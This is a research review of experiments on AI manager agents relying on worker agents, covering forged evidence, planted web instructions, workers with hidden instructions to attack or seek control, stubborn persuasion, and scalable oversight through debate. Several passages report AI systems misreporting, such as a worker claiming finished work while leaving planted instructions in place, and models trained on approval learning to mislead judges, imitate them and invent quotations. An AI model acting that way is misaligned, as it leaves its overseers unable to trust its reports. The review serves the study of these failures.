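Claude Code records the worker's messages, so Wang and Mannby could follow the combined forgery from the file to the manager's answer. When the manager opened the forged file itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 trials and accepted the forgery once. When Haiku read the file and reported back, it mentioned the missing provenance in only 96 of 180 trials. The manager gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 trials where Haiku left this out (64%), and in 21 of the 96 where Haiku included it (22%).

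The manager was therefore also at fault. If every report had included the warning and the manager had still been wrong 22% of the time, it would have made about 39 errors instead of 75. On this rough estimate, the missing warnings account for about half of the harm. The estimate could easily be off because the warnings weren't assigned at random, and a worker that mentioned the missing provenance may also have been more sceptical in the rest of its report.

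The false commentary shows that losing provenance doesn't always matter. Workers' reports kept the warning in only 55 of 180 trials, compared with 179 when the manager read the files. But the manager was wrong in 4 of the 55 trials where the report kept the warning (7%) and in 16 of the 125 where it didn't (13%), a difference that could be due to chance.

Language models tend to drop expressions of doubt when they summarize, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through a chain of 100 model calls, each instructed to share the important parts with the next AI. They repeated this 100 times. The name of the city survived in every chain, but about half of the expressions of doubt were gone after a single handover. Quotations and percentages also disappeared within a few steps. The experiment used one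 model and tracked only two expressions of doubt, so the exact rate may not apply to other reports. Still, a manager should expect a worker's summary to preserve a document's claims better than the reasons to doubt them.

Managers can also read a warning and fail to act on it, as happened in the 21 trials. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models claims backed by impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the number of customers surveyed. When asked to review that claim by itself, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the problem every time. When the claim was one of four conflicting messages and the model had to produce an estimate, it questioned the statistic in its reasoning only 15% of the time. In 65% of those cases, it still endorsed the source. Averaged over six models, the impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

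Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, more directly separated noticing that a source is unreliable from acting on it. They gave models two conflicting sources with different track records, then swapped the track records to see whether the answer changed. Eight of the 13 models correctly identified the more reliable source at least 98% of the time. Among these eight, the effect of the swap on their answers ranged from 0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B to 100 for GPT-6 Sol. A manager may therefore be able to explain why a report is doubtful without changing its answer. Preserving provenance should help some managers much more than others.

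### Delivery and checking

How a report reaches the manager also affects whether the manager believes it. Wang and Mannby gave models the same false text either as a worker's result or as a message from another agent of equal rank. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) as a worker's result, but in 18 of 39 (46%) as a message from a peer. The second group is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Models get most of their facts about files and test runs through tool results, so they may treat a worker's result as an observation rather than an opinion. If so, how much a manager believes a report depends partly on how the harness delivers it.

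Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation also removes what would prompt the manager to check. With the combined forgery, the manager in Claude Code took an average of 6.3 turns with its tools when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. A manager that searches the files tends to come across the genuine record and can compare it with the forgery, while one that receives a finished answer has less reason to keep looking.

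Wang and Mannby call this a hypothesis, because the manager that took fewer turns was also looking at different material. Another problem is that they removed the manager's file tools in the delegated condition, so it could do less with extra turns, apart from sending a worker back. To test the hypothesis, they would need to keep delegation the same and vary only whether the manager checks the genuine record.

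The attack did not work on a code repository, where a single search was enough to check the claim, and this result does fit the hypothesis. Much of the work people give coding agents may be safer for the same reason, but claims in research, legal review and other reading tasks are often harder to check.

### When the report is all the manager has

Wang and Mannby also simulated a chain of three agents to find out how far an error would spread. An attacker argued with a worker, and the worker reported its conclusion to a manager that saw neither the argument nor the original text. They tried five models as the manager, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The managers were right in all 780 trials with an honest worker, but wrong in 96% of trials with a worker under attack. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the manager repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases, although no manager was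 wrong when it also had the original text.

The 751 errors are weaker evidence of gullibility than they appear, because the question had two possible answers, the report supported one of them, and the manager had no other information. A perfectly rational manager that expected its worker to be right most of the time would also have repeated the answer, so a more capable manager couldn't do better by reasoning harder. The chain test shows how completely a manager can depend on a worker, which gives the worker an extreme form of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

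Wang and Mannby's simulated test of 13 models supports the same conclusion. While the original passage remained visible, 12 of the models never switched to the wrong answer in 180 trials, even when a supposed expert argued for it and offered a citation. Without the passage, six of those 12 gave the wrong answer in more than half of the trials with the same expert and citation.

### Losses without a forger

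In Wang and Mannby's experiments, managers made no errors when they delegated a search of files without forgeries. This is only weak evidence that delegation is harmless in ordinary use, because the questions were easy to delegate. Each depended on a single fact, and the worker could find the answer by itself.

Delegation does worse when the manager needs to combine facts. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 contradictions in sets of business documents by changing a number in some places and not in others. They then asked agents to review the documents and report any problems. When the manager had to leave all the reading to workers, the workers between them read both versions of a number in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for an agent working alone. But the final reports identified 13.2% of the contradictions, compared with 16.2% for the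 agent alone. The three-point drop is small for an experiment with 11 sets of documents, but the extra reading did not improve detection.

Most of the loss occurred when workers reported to the manager. They passed on both numbers for only 35.2% of the pairs they had read. A worker that has seen only one of the two numbers has little reason to think it matters, so it can leave that number out of an otherwise good summary. When a single worker had read both numbers, delegation did better than working alone on the same cases (34.2% vs. 22.5%). When the two numbers were split between workers, delegation did worse (10.0% vs. 18.9%). How a manager divides the reading can therefore determine whether anyone notices a contradiction.

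These losses occur even when the manager and worker are equally capable. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) used the same model in both roles and asked for facts such as the release years of books. For older facts, which the model might already have known, accuracy averaged 77% with or without forced delegation. For facts too recent to have been in its training data, accuracy was 75% when the model searched the web itself and 66% when it had to delegate. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth rates fell much further, from 89% to 35%.

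Some of these errors began with the manager. In one brief, it assumed a new novel was a film and sent the worker to look for the wrong thing. In another case, a website blocked the worker, the worker did not report this, and the manager kept making the same request. Managers also rejected correct answers. One worker found that a book had come out in 2016, but the manager remembered 2022 and decided the worker was wrong.

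A manager can therefore trust a worker too little as well as too much. Wang and Mannby used invented facts so that the manager would have no prior beliefs about them, which makes their comparison cleaner but less like normal work. Background knowledge would help a manager reject some false reports, but it would also lead the manager to reject some true ones, especially about recent events.

Evidence in a report can help the manager judge what it reads. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which workers send their manager a summary of their progress, a request and the tool results that support it. Leaving out any of the three reduced the system's success, and leaving out the tool results reduced it the most. The test averaged only two runs per change.

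Wang and Mannby forced the manager to delegate, which is another reason not to read their figures as failure rates for everyday use. Managers normally choose whether to delegate and can open files themselves. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave managers this choice, two GPT models created workers in only 19 of 44 runs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in all 22. Managers also did best when delegation was optional, identifying 24.2% of contradictions.

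Claude Code's built-in search worker once ran on a cheaper model by default. In October 2025, a product manager quoted on Simon Willison's blog announced that it used Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, if a manager on Opus starts a worker on Haiku, any workers created by that worker also run on Haiku by default, so a user who chooses a cheap worker today may get more of them than expected.

### Whether stronger workers solve the problem

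Error rates were near zero with equal workers, so using a strong model to read the evidence might be a simple remedy. Wang and Mannby tried eight pairings in their own harness, all with the repeated forgery.

| Manager | Worker | Wrong answers out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-4o-mini | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-4o-mini | 97 |
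| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5-nano | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

Changing the worker mattered a lot, while changing the manager from Opus to Sonnet made almost no difference. The table doesn't fully support Wang and Mannby's claim that harm rises steadily as the worker gets weaker. The worst worker, gpt-oss-20b, is more than two years newer than GPT-3.5-turbo and beats it on most general tests. Harm may depend on a specific ability, such as noticing when a record doesn't fit with the others, and general capability may be only a rough guide to that ability. The table also has no workers of intermediate strength, so it can't show how strong a worker needs to be.

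On tasks without forged evidence, findings differ on whether to spend more on the manager or the worker. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a small manager that reasoned before acting scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 on general assistant tasks with workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 as the worker scored between 86.7% and 93.3% on medical tasks, whichever model did the planning. A weak worker may be good enough for many jobs, and a company that tests it only on those jobs could easily miss how it handles forged evidence.

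Strong models can also be misled by forged documents. In another simulation, where models had no files to search, Wang and Mannby gave 18 models either a forged document or another agent's unsupported claim. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol always switched to the wrong answer when given the forged document, but never when given the claim. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, switched 8% of the time for the document and 51% for the claim. Across the 18 models, those that resisted one tended to accept the other. Strong models seem to trust documents, which helps when they can compare several but misleads them when their only document is forged. Even in the file store, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol nearly always accepted the false correction once its flaws were removed, so there is little reason to expect them to catch it as workers.

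Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Paradox*, found that more capable workers made managers easier to mislead, because they stated mistaken conclusions with more certainty. This seems to contradict Wang and Mannby's results, but both can hold because noticing a flaw and writing persuasively are different abilities. If the manager errs only when its worker does, then

P(manager misled) = P(worker fooled) × P(manager follows | worker fooled).

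A stronger worker can be fooled less often but persuade the manager more often when it is fooled. Suppose a weak worker is fooled half of the time and its hesitant reports persuade the manager in 40% of those cases, so the manager is misled 20% of the time. A stronger worker persuades the manager in 90% of the cases where it is fooled. The manager is then misled 9% of the time if the stronger worker is fooled 10% of the time, and 36% of the time if it is fooled 40% of the time. With these numbers, the stronger worker is an improvement only if it is fooled less than about 22% of the time.

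*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which covers 91,000 conversations with people, found that the most persuasive models tended to give the least accurate information. Training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AI managers may not respond to the same things as people do, but training a worker to write convincing reports could also make it less accurate.

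In Wang and Mannby's file store, the forgeries had flaws that strong workers nearly always caught, so the first probability was close to zero and persuasive writing could rarely do harm. A misleading story without such flaws could fool a strong worker about as often as a weak one, so the confidence of the report would matter much more. A stronger worker is a good defence against errors it can recognise, but it may increase the harm from errors it can't.

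## Experiments on a manager that weighs several workers

Asking several workers can protect a manager from one worker's false report only if the workers' evidence overlaps, their errors differ and the manager acts on the disagreement. In the release example, each of the five workers reads different material, and only one reports on the tests. If that worker falsely stated that all tests passed, nothing in the other four reports would contradict it.

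### One liar among four

Anthropic tested a manager whose sources did overlap. A model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted informants, called scouts, each of which reported part of the truth, such as the speed of one route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody told the model that any scout might be unreliable.

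Suppose traffic on a route moves at 60 km/h. Two honest scouts report this, and the liar reports 15. The average is 45, so a manager that trusts everyone would wrongly prefer another route at 50. A manager that notices two scouts contradicting the third can drop the third report and get 60. Anthropic compared the models with a rule that averages all reports and a rule that excludes the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it.

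As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the rule that excludes the liar, so some models can learn to distrust a source without being warned.

The test was easier for the manager than most real work. The liar followed a script and didn't adapt, for instance by lying only about things no other scout could see. The test also gave the model a series of reports to learn from, while a manager that starts fresh workers for one job often gets a single report from each. Overlap also increases the amount of reading. If three workers read every file in the release example, the total would rise from 200,000 to 600,000 tokens.

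### Facts that only one worker has

In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the test in 1985 with groups of students choosing a student president. The groups usually failed to pick the best candidate when the facts in that candidate's favour were divided among the members.

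This could happen to a manager whose four workers all know the same three reasons to release the software, while each also knows a different reason to wait. Each worker sees three reasons to release and one to wait, so it recommends release. A manager that counts recommendations finds four for release and none for waiting, but a manager that counts each distinct reason once finds three for release and four for waiting.

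An agent that had all the facts chose the right option nearly every time. Over 400 runs per model, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of runs with groups of Mythos 5 agents, but in only 17% to 36% with groups of the other models. If four voters tossed coins, at least three would pick the right option 5/16 of the time, or 31%, so the other groups did little better than chance at best, and some did much worse.

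These groups had no manager. The agents talked and then voted, so a fact could fail to affect the vote because its holder never mentioned it or gave in once the others agreed. Workers that report separately to a manager cannot give in to one another, which should help. But they may still leave the fact out, as workers often did with the contradictory numbers in the study by Zhang, Yu and colleagues.

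Being more sceptical of a lone report helps the manager with the lying scout but hurts it with the hidden profile. Suppose three reports agree, one dissents, and the dissenter is right in a share q of such cases. The manager is right 1 − q of the time if it always sides with the majority, and q of the time if it always sides with the dissenter. Adjusting its general level of trust only moves its accuracy between these two figures. To do better in both situations, it needs a way to distinguish them.

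A manager can get a clue about whether a lone report is a lie by checking if it contradicts what other workers observed. The lying scout contradicts other scouts about the same road, while a worker with an unshared fact may contradict nobody because the others never looked at what it reports. A careful liar could get past this check by lying only about things no other worker has looked at. Anthropic argues that people handle the problem with institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review, which agents don't yet have. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a capable model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

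### Workers with power to act

Weighing reports is harder when the workers can also change files. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks based on 30 risky situations, such as a web page with planted instructions or a harmful add-on. The manager could not inspect or change files itself, so it had to use four workers. One had private instructions to ignore the risk, carry out the attack or seek control of the work, while the other three served the user. Eight models acted as the manager, some in more than one of three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), making 16 systems in total.

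The benchmark tracks four kinds of authority that a manager can give a worker:

- **Scope:** the worker receives part of the job.
- **Verification:** the worker checks something.
- **Adoption:** the manager accepts the worker's recommendation.
- **Execution:** the worker's response governs the change to the files.

In one run, a user asked for documentation of an add-on that contained planted instructions. The manager, GPT-5.6-Luna, let one worker edit the files and had a second review the result. The reviewer correctly warned that the planted instructions still worked. The manager passed the warning to the first worker, which left the instructions in place but reported that it had finished, and the manager accepted the report. The reviewer could check the work, but the first worker decided whether to act on the warning and made the edits.

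Mao and colleagues looked at runs in which some of the returned evidence contradicted the risky worker's recommendation. On average across the 16 systems, the manager still adopted the recommendation or let the risky worker's response determine the change in 72.0% of these runs. The rate ranged from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 in OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode.

This rate covers only runs in which something contradicted the risky worker, and it counts the manager's decision regardless of the final state of the files, so it does not measure how often harm occurred. Kimi-K2.6 scored 13.6 out of 100 for harm at the end of its runs, while GPT-5.6-Sol in the same harness scored 20.5, although it stayed with the risky worker in only 48.6% of contradicted runs. When managers adopted unsafe advice, the dangerous action followed in only 42.6% of tasks. Workers also seem to have rarely kept their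 authority after being contradicted. Mao and colleagues count 760 such runs, or 2.7% of the 27,826 valid runs.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash made these judgements. Human experts rescored 96 runs and disagreed with the model in seven of them about whether the risky worker had kept its authority after being contradicted. Agreement was good overall, but because the event is uncommon, a few mistakes per hundred runs could change the 72.0% considerably.

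### Whether consulting all four helps

In some tasks the manager had to consult all four workers, and in others it could choose how many. The table compares these two setups, using only tasks in which at least one worker gave an unsafe response.

| Outcome | Manager chooses how many | All four consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Manager adopts unsafe advice | 63.8% | 33.5% |
| Some evidence contradicts the risky response | 16.2% | 35.2% |
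| Some evidence supports the risky response | 39.0% | 64.5% |
| Risk carries through to the final state | 28.6% | about 24% |

Consulting all four workers nearly halved how often the manager adopted unsafe advice but did much less to prevent the consequences of that advice. The extra reports supported the risky response more than they contradicted it. When the manager consulted all four and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. A worker that gives a safer response often raises no objection, because it can do its own part safely without mentioning that another worker's plan is dangerous. In 48.8% of tasks, nothing in the four reports contradicted any response.

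Extra reports also help less when they arrive after a worker has acted. In one run, the risky worker had already changed a phone number in a file before the manager assigned it any writing. Risk carried through in 13.4% of tasks when contradicting evidence led to a correction before the first action, compared with 56.5% when the correction came later. The effects of a completed dangerous action remained in 96.1% of cases. A manager that collects four opinions can therefore reach the right conclusion too late to prevent harm, which cannot happen in experiments where workers only answer questions.

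Starting more workers doesn't guarantee more reports, either. Even when the harness started every worker the manager requested, a safer response reached the manager in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode, 51.3% in Pi and 20.0% in OpenClaw. The harnesses ran different sets of managers, so the gap is not due to the harnesses alone. Within OpenClaw, a safer response reached GLM-5.2 in 61.0% of tasks and Minimax-M2.5 in 7.0%.

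### The effect of a worker's label

TrustFork's managers received a description of each worker before any work began. Depending on the task, the description hid the worker's identity or stated its model, capability tier or relation to the manager's own model family, either truthfully or falsely. In groups with workers from several families, managers gave the worker from their own family about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split would have given it.

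Managers obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The later effects were smaller, with the risky response governing execution in 25.3% of tasks instead of 18.1%. False capability tiers mainly changed the order in which managers consulted workers, raising the share of tasks in which they called the risky worker first from 12.3% to 33.9%.

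Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the label alone, but their design doesn't fully support that. In the paired examples they describe, the set of worker models changed along with the label, so some of the difference may come from the workers. A label doesn't show whether somebody has tampered with a worker's instructions or the files it reads. A manager has reason to prefer a stronger model for a hard job, but that preference should not outweigh specific evidence that this worker's advice is dangerous. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences Mao and colleagues tried.

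### A worker that never changes its mind

A manager that receives conflicting reports may ask its workers for another round of answers. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if one worker repeats the same answer every round. They used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people in a group influence one another. In each round, an agent forms a new view by combining its starting view, its current view and the views it hears.

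Suppose a manager has four workers. The manager and three of the workers start out certain that the company should wait, which counts as 0. The fourth worker always says to release, which counts as 1. The manager hears all four equally, and the workers hear only the manager. Everyone except the fourth worker follows the rule

new view = 0.2 × starting view + 0.4 × current view + 0.4 × average view heard.

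In the first round, the manager receives an average of 0.25 and moves to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The honest workers do not move until the second round, because in the first they are responding to a manager still at 0.

| Round | Manager | Each honest worker |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 0.167 |

No agent gets new information after the first round, but the manager ends up two and a half times as far from its starting view as it was after that round. This is partly because the honest workers pick up some of the fourth worker's opinion from the manager and then report it back as their own. If they never heard the manager's view, the manager would stop at 0.167.

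The weight that agents give their starting view matters most. If it falls from 20% to 5%, with the rest split evenly as before, the manager ends at 0.59. If it falls to zero, every agent eventually agrees with the worker that never yields, however many honest workers there are. Adding honest workers helps when agents still give their starting view some weight. With eight workers instead of four, and the original 20% weight, the manager ends at 0.14.

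Abedini and colleagues tested the theory on six language models, using 200 multiple-choice questions about common sense and choosing software tools. In each group of six agents, one attacker had instructions to defend a wrong answer for ten rounds. They used questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker, and measured how often an honest agent began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. This happened 24% of the time when the attacker was a worker, 33% when all the agents could talk to each other, and 65% when the attacker was the manager.

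The 24% covers the honest workers as well as the manager. The manager's own error rate may be higher, because the manager hears the stubborn worker directly. The result also depends heavily on the model. With an especially stubborn and persuasive attacker, averages over the three arrangements ranged from 9% for GPT-OSS-120B to 49% for Ministral-3-14B. Larger groups generally resisted better, as the theory predicts.

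The equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the beliefs that agents stated over the ten rounds. Abedini and colleagues fitted its weights after the fact, which makes a close match easier, but weights fitted to the first rounds also predicted the beliefs in the last three fairly well. The agents had no files to consult, so discussion was their only source of new information, whereas a manager that can open the test log has a better way to settle a disagreement.

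In products such as Claude Code, a worker normally reports once, as in the first round of the example. The later rounds matter when a manager doubts a report and sends the worker back to reconsider. If the worker returns with the same claim and no new evidence, the manager should not become more confident in it, but the experiment suggests that many models do.

### Confirmations that share a source

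Several workers may agree because they all relied on the same mistaken source. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that a release is ready or not, and each report is right 80% of the time. Each favourable report multiplies the odds that the release is ready by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three independent favourable reports raise the odds to 64 to 1, or about 98% confidence. If all three workers copied the same status page, the manager has only one piece of evidence, and its confidence should be only 80%.

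*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) lists this error among 13 risks for groups of agents in companies and calls it "false corroboration from shared provenance". Its example is three departments that each approve a purchase after looking at the same dashboard. The paper defines this risk but does not measure it, because its experiments cover only five of the 13.

In one case from existing records of agents answering test questions, one agent wrote a program that gave the answer options arbitrary scores, another ran it and returned the result, and their agreement was treated as confirmation in the final answer. In a more harmful case in TrustFork, a worker followed instructions planted on a web page and deleted a file. The worker sent to verify the result then read the same page and carried out the same deletion.

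There is only indirect evidence on how often managers count one source several times. Wang and Mannby's repeated forgery often misled systems with weak workers, but it was the workers who counted it several times, not the manager. A direct test would give a manager the same number of favourable reports in two conditions, based on separate sources in one and a shared source in the other, and compare the manager's confidence.

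Workers can also make the same mistake without sharing a source if they run on the same model. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents on a programming project, 18 chose exactly the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents that had picked similar projects ran into similar failures. If the errors of n workers have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

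n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.5, five workers are worth 1.7 independent workers, and a hundred are worth just under two. The true correlation for any particular job is unknown, and agents with different briefs and files should be less alike.

Using workers from different model families might reduce the overlap. In TrustFork, when a single worker from the manager's own family supplied the contradicting evidence, the manager still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when that worker came from another family. But the cases also differed in other ways. When the correction came from the same family, the manager had consulted the risky worker first much more often, and other evidence more often supported the risky response.

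### Workers that rate their own ability

Before a manager weighs reports, it has to decide which workers to ask. Ma and colleagues tested a manager that read three reviewers' descriptions of their own abilities, then chose one to review a software contract. Only the legal reviewer could open the company policies needed to recognise the most important flaw, a clause on where the supplier could store data. The manager chose a different reviewer in 149 of 240 runs (62.1%).

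The choice led to more missed flaws. The generalist received 57.1% of all contracts and caught the flaw in 35.4% of them, while the legal reviewer caught it in 84.1% of the contracts it received.

Ma and colleagues also checked the self-ratings by having each reviewer work alone on the same contract. The commercial reviewer overrated itself the most, by an average of 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1, but managers rarely chose it. The generalist's average rating almost exactly matched its measured skill. These ratings had only three levels and covered one contract, so they are a rough guide. Even so, inflated self-ratings do not seem to explain most of the bad choices.

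Deadlines explain more of the manager's wrong choices. The manager had 12 hours to finish the review, and the legal reviewer's instructions led it to give a realistic estimate of several days. When the researchers removed the time pressure from the manager's brief, the rate of wrong choices fell from 77% to 20%. A worker that is honest about how long careful work takes can therefore lose the job to one that promises a quick answer.

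Competition made the generalist describe itself more assertively in 12 of 30 runs and less assertively in 7, but it did not clearly change how often the manager chose wrongly. Ma and colleagues also name a longer-term risk but do not measure it. Over many rounds, workers could learn that confident claims win assignments and inflate their ratings accordingly. Workers with no memory of earlier jobs could learn this habit only in training.

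## Experiments on weaker judges and stronger advisers

A manager usually has to rely on a better-informed worker's account when deciding about its work. Research on scalable oversight has studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a judge answers a question with help from an adviser who knows more and may be arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the adviser misleads the judge.

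### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one of two answers, and the judge can usually ask questions before choosing. Researchers have the adviser defend the right answer in half of the trials and the wrong one in the other half, without telling the judge which. In debate, two advisers defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments before the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, hoping that it would be easier to refute a lie than to defend it. Researchers later added consultancy as a baseline for debate.

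A worker reporting to a manager resembles consultancy more than debate, because the manager gets one account of the evidence and nobody is assigned to contradict it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same point about people deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. A manager could create a debate by telling two workers to defend opposite conclusions, but it normally gives each worker a different part of the task.

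Let p be the share of trials in which the judge accepts the adviser's answer when it is right, and q the share when it is wrong. With the adviser right half of the time,

accuracy = p/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

If a judge always believes the adviser, then p = q = 1 and the judge's accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Accuracy above 50% therefore measures how well the judge tells good advice from bad.

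### The experiments of 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. The advisers and the best AI judge all ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model. That judge therefore lacked information rather than ability, as managers often do.

| Judge | No adviser | One adviser (consultancy) | Two opposed advisers (debate) |
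|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

By the formula above, the AI judge in consultancy accepted right advice only 8 percentage points more often than wrong advice. For human judges, the gap was 56 points.

Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive by having them write up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate in debate, where the opponent's arguments improved too, but less accurate in consultancy. They suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so selection could improve their arguments for wrong answers more.

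When a lone adviser misled human judges, it was most often because the judges had failed to get the key passage of the story from the adviser. A manager agent can be misled in the same way if it doesn't think to ask a worker about skipped tests.

The advisers could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, the judges' accuracy fell in both consultancy and debate. Judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Without verified quotations, an adviser arguing for the wrong answer can invent a different story, and the judge cannot tell.

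*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When only the advisers had the source article, most judges did better with a debate than by guessing alone, but every judge, even the weak ones, did best by reading the article directly. When judge and advisers had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

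A worker normally reports what it believes, so the most relevant trials are those in which the adviser defended the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right for 88% of questions with an article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. Judges found a lone adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so p and q were nearly equal. Adding an opponent led judges to reject many more of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. Judges may have struggled to spot wrong answers partly because advisers make mistakes on hard questions, where judges are also weak. Managers face the same problem, since workers are most likely to be wrong about things that are hard to check.

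### Advisers trained to win approval

None of these advisers had trained on the judge's verdicts. But developers do train models on approval, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after models had this training, the rate at which people accepted their wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead. The result fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which a model can raise its score by making its grader overestimate it.

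In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) replaced the human with a weaker AI judge. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, accepted its solution. The trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to cite authority, to claim that problems were flawed and, above all, to insert comments that imitated the judge. These imitations appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

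This experiment is close to a test of whether workers learn to slant their reports to win an AI manager's approval. But the model was explaining a solution, not describing what it had done, and the judge could have checked every step of the visible argument. A judge that reads only a summary has less information, so the model's incentive to persuade could be stronger.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model as both solver and critic, rewarding the critic when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when software checked the answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which was a bigger benefit than the higher peak because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

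Critics can learn to fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote very long critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to at most 150 words. With a deliberately weakened judge, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

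### Results with newer models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser on little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Across all the judges in each group, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement with debate is unlikely to be chance. But the final scores differ by only nine points, with fewer than 100 judges in each group, so they are weak evidence that debate leaves people better informed than consultancy does.

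AI judges often did worse after hearing advice. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of questions correctly before a consultancy and 76.6% after it. Copying the adviser every time would have lowered its accuracy to 50%, so the drop is as large as if it had copied the adviser in 23% of trials and kept its own answer in the rest. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, did little for several other models, and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Stronger models have since replaced all of these judges, but the results still show that a judge that already knows a lot can lose accuracy by listening to advice.

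*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about Covid and climate. A lone adviser helped AI judges when it was right and seriously hurt their performance when it was wrong, while debate had smaller effects in both directions.

Debate does not remove the advantage of clever wording. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers used only tricks that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so tricks not screened this way would probably have less effect.

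*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a judge whose position was closer to a manager's. An adviser wrote its own solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended it. A critic, running on the same model as the adviser, could agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole problem and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of adviser and judge, the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when the critic was added, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

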